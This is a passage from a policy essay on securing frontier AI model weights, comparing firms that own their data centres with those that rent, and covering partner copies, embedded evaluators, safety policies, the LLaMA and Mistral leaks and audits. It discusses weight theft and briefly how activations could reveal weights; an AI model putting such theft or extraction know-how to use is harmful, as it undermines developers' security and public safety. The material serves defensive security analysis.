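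Apple's arrangement with Google falls between these cases. Google Cloud is due to host part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Any Google model in that part would stay inside Google's data centres and would not need a new landlord, but a Google model in the parts that Apple runs elsewhere would be a partner copy. Google would be the landlord for Apple's own models in the part it hosts.

Hosting other companies also makes an integrated firm a more valuable target. Google has contracts to provide computing for Anthropic, OpenAI and Apple, and it also develops Gemini. An attacker who gained control of its cloud might reach several companies' models in one operation, which could justify more effort than any single model would. Developers that rent from Google would share the consequences of attacks that its size attracts.

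Integration therefore reduces the number of copies a firm must place with partners, possibly to zero, while a developer that rents its computing power always needs at least one. Beyond that minimum, the number depends mostly on sales and on the supply of computing power. Anthropic signed with SpaceX because it had too little capacity for its customers, but a slower-growing tenant could keep its best model with a single carefully chosen host. Google could keep its best Gemini model in its own data centers and offer only weaker ones to customers who insist on running Gemini themselves. On the public evidence, integration is an advantage here, but only as long as the firm is willing to turn down some business.

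### Models small enough to give away

Some copies of the weights need less protection than others. A model made for a phone or a web browser runs on a device that belongs to someone else. The owner can take the device apart, and the developer can't physically guard millions of devices. The developer should therefore assume that anyone determined enough can extract the model, and should ship only weights that it could tolerate seeing published.

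A model with 4 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 2 gigabytes, a thousandth the size of a 2-terabyte frontier model. The smaller model is also much less capable, so a thief gains less by running it without restrictions. Some developers publish such models, and OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft allows the company to release the weights of models that meet certain capability criteria.

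Stealing a small model does not give the thief the frontier model's weights, even if the developer trained the small model on the frontier model's answers and it learned some of the same behaviour. Counting phones that run small models as partner copies would therefore make an integrated firm that ships such models look far more exposed than it is.

The difficult cases are in the middle, such as last year's best model, which may still help someone carry out a cyberattack, or a fairly powerful model that a customer may want to run on its own machines. Age and size are poor guides to how dangerous these models are. Before deciding where the weights may go, a developer has to test what a thief could do with the model after removing its restrictions and training it further.

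### Evaluators inside the company

Some outsiders need access to check a developer's work. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. thezvi notes in his reading of the October prospectus that Anthropic is prepared to do this alone but wants the rest of its plan for slowing frontier development to apply across the industry.

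Embedded evaluators could become another group able to steal the weights. If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of stealing them in a given year, as assumed earlier, ten evaluators who could copy the weights would add about one percentage point to the yearly chance of insider theft. The evaluators' employer would also become a supplier whose laptops and accounts an attacker might use.

Most of an evaluator's work does not require that level of access. To test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, an evaluator needs to send it questions and read the answers, preferably from a version that doesn't refuse. Checking how fast a company is developing new models requires training plans, records of computing use and conversations with staff. To learn what a thief could do by training the model further, an evaluator can fine-tune it through the two narrow functions that RAND proposes for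 a company's own researchers, neither of which reveals the weights.

Studying a model's internal workings is harder to do safely because researchers look at activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and these can reveal the weights. A simple layer multiplies its input by a table of weights to produce its output. Someone who collects enough different inputs and their exact outputs can work out the whole table by solving simultaneous equations.

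An output limit still works against this method. A layer with *n* inputs and *m* outputs has *n* × *m* weights. Solving for them takes *n* separate examples with *m* output numbers each, or *n* × *m* numbers in total, so the thief has to take out about as much data as he would by copying the layer directly. Evaluators could therefore run their own programs next to the weights and take away summaries, under the same monthly limit that RAND suggests for employees.

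Evaluators who are kept away from the weights have difficulty confirming that they are testing the right model. A company could give them a safer version than the one its customers or researchers use. The consultants who reviewed Google's Private AI Compute faced a similar problem because they had to trust Google's tools and a shared screen for some checks.

Attestation could help if it covered a fingerprint of the weights as well as the software. If the fingerprints from the test machines and the machines that serve customers matched, that would show that both use identical weights without revealing the weights. The evaluators, not the company, would have to choose which machines to check. They would also need to compare the software around the model, since two services with the same weights can behave differently if their instructions or filters differ.

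Vetting evaluators can conflict with their independence. The SL5 draft's screening rules would make sense for an evaluator who works near the weights, but a developer that decides who passes could keep out its sharpest critics. A government or another outside body could do the vetting instead, and the developer could object only for stated security reasons.

Ownership makes little difference to evaluators who only test a model, because they can do so from any secure office. Ownership matters more if they also want to examine how well the weights are protected. Google can open its own data centres to them, but Anthropic would need the consent of each landlord, some of which are competitors with secrets of their own in the same buildings.

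## What developers promise and what outsiders can verify

If owning the full stack makes weights safer in practice, integrated firms should be able to promise more protection than developers that rent infrastructure, or they should have lost fewer weights. There is little public evidence on either point, and most of it comes from the companies themselves.

### What Google and Anthropic promise

Many developers publish a frontier safety policy, a set of rules for keeping the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve such developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Google and Anthropic are the most useful pair to compare here because Google owns nearly the whole stack and Anthropic rents most of its computing power. Two policies are too few to show how integrated firms behave as a group.

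Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its security recommendations on what a model can do. If a model could add to expected harm on a severe scale from cyberattacks, mass manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, Google recommends SL2+, its name for RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These measures include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and round-the-clock incident response. Google recommends SL3 for a model that has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and SL4 for one that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost.

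Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which combine security controls with filters against misuse. It thinks the industry would probably need security roughly at SL4 for a model that could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons. It recommends the same for a model that could replace all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

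| | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.1, April 2026 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| Model that helps with chemical or biological weapons | SL2+ | At least the existing ASL-3 protections; roughly SL4 recommended to the industry for new kinds of weapon |
| Model that greatly speeds up AI research | SL3 | Research projects on stronger security, and central logs of critical development work; roughly SL4 recommended to the industry |
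| Model that fully automates AI research | SL4, which Google says the whole field must adopt | Same as the row above |
| Attackers beyond the promise | State operations at SL2+ and SL3; top-priority state operations at SL4 | No unconditional promise of SL4, the level meant for ordinary state operations |
| Room for exceptions | Google may accept a lower level that it judges adequate | Goals for stronger security are public targets, not hard commitments |
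| Checks | Internal reviews and penetration tests | Yearly outside review of procedures; outside review of some risk reports |

Google's promise is easier to place on RAND's scale, but it is looser than RAND's own levels because Google adopts each level's goals without the specific measures RAND lists. Google's 2024 list included TPUs with confidential computing, but its 2026 framework describes SL4 more broadly, saying it may include isolated weights, better data centre security and a smaller attack surface. It is much harder for an outsider to judge whether a data centre's security is better than to find out whether a chip has a certain feature.

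Google's reasons for stopping at SL2+ are also open to question. It argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons have modest resources, so they probably couldn't steal the weights themselves. But a crime syndicate could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and a much weaker group could then use them. For cyberattacks, Google accepts that states might want the model but expects automated defences to limit the damage from a theft. It concludes that higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

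Google DeepMind argues that the benefit of models that speed up AI research will come from combining them with a company's own working methods. If so, the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. This is plausible if the thief is a small competitor, but a leading state could hire enough engineers to build its own methods around the stolen model.

Google says its actual security may often exceed these levels. That is quite possible, since it has protected email and cloud customers for many years, but outsiders cannot count on protection that Google has not promised.

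### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risks acceptable. Under what Anthropic calls an "if-then" approach, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards, including safeguards against theft, if a model crossed a certain threshold. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, turned the most demanding measures into recommendations for the industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

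Anthropic's main reason for the change is that if one developer paused alone, less careful companies could set the pace of development. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes another justification in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very burdensome measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A softer promise could therefore make Anthropic more honest about its models, though it would also be a weaker guarantee of their security.

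Google raised its security standard for misuse risks to SL2+, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on the Frontier Risk newsletter. But Google allows itself to use less than the recommended level if it judges its security adequate, for example because its protections match what other companies apply to similar models. If every developer relied on that comparison, none would have to improve first.

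There is a reasonable argument for considering what rivals do. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of losing its weights. The chance that at least one company loses them is about 23 percent. If one company spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 1 percent, that chance falls only to about 19 percent. If all five do so, it falls to about 5 percent. A company acting alone therefore reduces the risk to the public only slightly, even though it cuts its own risk by four-fifths.

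The argument is weaker for a company whose model is well ahead of the others, since a thief can't get an equally good one elsewhere. Anthropic promises that if it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its automated research threshold, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

A developer whose promise depends on what rivals do needs reliable information about them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply. Google would need to know how well other companies guard their weights before it could say that its own security matches theirs. Neither company can learn this from published policies alone.

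Anthropic's recommendations would also affect how it treats the companies that host it. Anthropic suggests that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not regard one another as threats to their weights. Google and SpaceXAI both host Anthropic and compete with it, so under such a regime Anthropic might no longer have to plan for attacks by either company. Their employees could still steal the weights for themselves or for a foreign state, so a credible regime would have to cover how each company supervises the people who can access the machines its customers rent.

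Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, already reviews major contracts such as deployment partnerships for consistency with it. This review could stop Anthropic from placing weights with a careless host, although the officer must also approve development and deployment decisions and may face pressure to find more computing power.

### What outside reviewers can see

Outsiders who assess these promises mostly review documents. METR compares the developers' published policies. The Frontier Risk review calls Google's new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on the company's judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. These criticisms of the policy are useful, but the reviewers did not test whether anyone could copy Gemini's weights.

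Any rating that relies on published documents rewards a company for explaining its security clearly, and a company with excellent but secret defences will score badly. Secrecy can be legitimate, because a detailed description of guards, networks and alarms would help an attacker, but it can also hide poor security. A low score may therefore mean that a company is insecure, or only that it discloses little.

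Anthropic gives outsiders more access than a published policy alone would. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report covering its security measures and how well they work, though it can remove sensitive details from the public version. Under some conditions, it must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete version and ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on companies like Anthropic.

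However, this review is required only when a report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's board of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also request one. The reviewers judge the report's reasoning, and under the policy they should have experience testing models for dangerous abilities. They may know little about door alarms or firmware, so they might spot a weak argument about security but be unable to tell whether the claims behind a convincing one are true.

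Anthropic also plans to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy says this check will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its risk reports on time even if its weights were easy to steal.

Google and Amazon have given outsiders more access to their systems. NCC Group's reviews of Google's Private AI Compute and Amazon's Nitro are better evidence about security than a review of a policy, but neither measured the risk to the weights of that company's best model.

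On this evidence, the firm that owns its full stack has set clearer security levels, while the developer that rents its data centres has promised more outside review. Ownership probably doesn't explain either difference, because any developer can name a RAND security level or invite a reviewer, whether or not it owns a data centre.

### The two leaks that RAND cites

Known leaks of model weights would be better evidence than developers' promises if there were more of them. RAND's 2024 report cites two, and neither began with a break-in at a data centre.

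In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network, and Meta could not take the copies back. Meta had sent the weights to many outside researchers, so the security of its own buildings could not have prevented the leak.

The other leak involved Mistral. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, the website where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. He described it as an old model in compressed form, which is one reason to hesitate before counting the leak as the loss of one of the most capable models of its time.

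Both leaks came from copies that the developer had given to someone else. They support the view that partner copies are dangerous, and they show that an integrated firm can lose its advantage by sharing weights freely. They provide little evidence about whether Google's data centres are safer than Anthropic's rented ones, because neither leak required breaking into a data centre.

The public record has not grown much since. The Reuters reporter Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (2026) that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing model weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation by Chinese companies, but these should not count as weight theft in a comparison of data centres.

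### Why a clean record proves little

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and the model running, so the developer may not notice the theft unless it records how much data leaves its machines. A spy agency has good reason to keep the theft secret, since a developer that learns of it can fix the weakness and warn others. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because someone published the files, which thieves who want to use a model privately would not do.

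A developer that discovers a theft may also prefer to keep it quiet, because the news could frighten customers and investors. Google aims to share information with the authorities if one of its models reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. But Google would judge that risk itself, and even if it told the authorities, the public might never hear about it.

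A clean public record can be weak evidence of security. Suppose an integrated firm has a 5 percent chance each year of having its weights stolen, a renting developer has a 10 percent chance, and only one theft in five becomes public. After three years, the chance that the public has heard of no theft is about 97 percent for the integrated firm and 94 percent for the renting developer. Someone who began with no idea which company was safer should now be only about 51 percent confident that it is the integrated firm, even though that firm has half the yearly risk.

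If every theft became public, the same clean records would raise that confidence only to about 54 percent. Disclosure helps, but there are so few frontier developers and thefts of frontier weights that settling the question by counting thefts would take many years. Attempted thefts are more common and could be more informative.

### Khanna's letters

In letters dated 30 September 2026, US Representative Ro Khanna asked the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their companies' model weights. He also asked what the companies do to prevent such thefts. Khanna represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China.

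Khanna warned that if China stole advanced weights, it could wipe out the American lead in AI, and that if a hostile group stole them, it could endanger humanity. He argued that the country's security and economic prospects had never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a few companies. Alper reports that the five companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

The five include integrated firms and companies that rent most of their computing power, so full answers could allow a better comparison than any public source does now. The number of reported attempts would still be hard to interpret, because companies can report only the attempts they detect. If one company detected 90 of 100 attempts and another detected 60 of 150, the second would report fewer attempts even though it faced more and missed 90, compared with 10 at the first.

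Answers would be more useful if they described, for each attempt, which system the attacker entered, who owned the machines, how long the attacker stayed, how much data the attacker took and who noticed. With enough cases, investigators could see whether attacks most often begin with landlords' staff, unrelated products or the developer's own employees. The companies could give Congress these details privately, since publishing them would help other attackers.

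According to Alper's list, Khanna did not write to Amazon or Microsoft, although both host other developers' models. An attempt to steal Claude's weights from an Amazon data centre might appear only in Amazon's records, in which case Anthropic could honestly answer that it knew of none. Questions about weight theft should therefore also go to the companies that host the models.

The Office of Senator Banks (2026) had announced earlier letters to nine companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, on 30 April. The letters asked how the companies detect Chinese espionage and manage insider threats, and whether they could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models. They also asked whether the companies had policies for reporting the security threats they detected to the US government. That question suggests that Congress could not assume companies would report such threats.

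### Who checks a firm that owns every layer

A developer that rents data center capacity has at least one outside company with a reason to examine its security. The developer can demand evidence about the operator's guards and administrators before it delivers the weights, and the operator can object if the developer's staff break site rules. An integrated firm replaces contracts with an outside operator with agreements between its own departments, whose managers answer to the same chief executive.

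The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would leave a firm that owns its full stack to judge itself on many important points. The firm's chief security officer or a site's security manager could accredit the building. The firm would also decide which of its models are capable enough to need SL5 protection and which operations on them require two people's approval. Under pressure to release a product, it could narrow either category without formally breaking the standard. Developers that rent have the same freedom, but a landlord or tenant may notice when practice falls short.

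Mutual inspection has limits. A small tenant may get a certificate and a summary instead of a visit. A landlord usually can't see what the tenant's software does, and confidential computing would, by design, prevent it from looking. If either side finds a weakness, both may want to keep it secret, because disclosure could drive away the landlord's other customers and alarm the tenant's. Inspection by a business partner can therefore make the weights safer without giving the public any evidence that they are safer.

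An independent auditor could provide that evidence for both kinds of company, for example by checking each of RAND's 262 SL3 controls at Google and at Anthropic and comparing the results. The controls come from a NIST catalogue, so auditors would not have to learn an entirely new system. But RAND meant the controls to guide improvements, so someone would still have to decide what evidence shows that a company meets each one.

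The auditor also has to choose which sites to visit. Suppose a company keeps its weights at 40 sites, and the copies at two of them are poorly guarded. An auditor who visits five sites at random has a 76 percent chance of missing both, and one who visits 20 still has a 24 percent chance. The auditor would do better to start with a complete list of copies and visit the sites with the most unusual arrangements. If the developer rents its computing, that list has to include every partner that holds the weights, and each partner has to let the auditor in.

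Tests could supplement the inspections. A company could place a dummy file as large as its model next to the real weights and ask professional attackers to steal it. If 20 independent attempts all failed, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that the success rate for attacks of that kind was below about 14 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 2 percent would take about 149 attempts, all failures. Testers would also learn how long the company took to notice them, which they couldn't learn from a checklist.

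Such tests become less informative near the top of RAND's scale, because no auditor is likely to spend $1 billion and several years imitating a leading state's most important operation. For SL5, auditors would have to rely more on inspecting the design and on help from government agencies that know how states attack. An integrated firm might need to open only its own sites to this scrutiny, but it would have no landlord or tenant to insist on it.

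Alper reports that President Trump said technology executives had agreed to voluntary AI standards. Those standards may lead to more audits, but if each company can choose its auditor and define the scope, the audits may not cover the machines that hold the weights, and the results may be impossible to compare.
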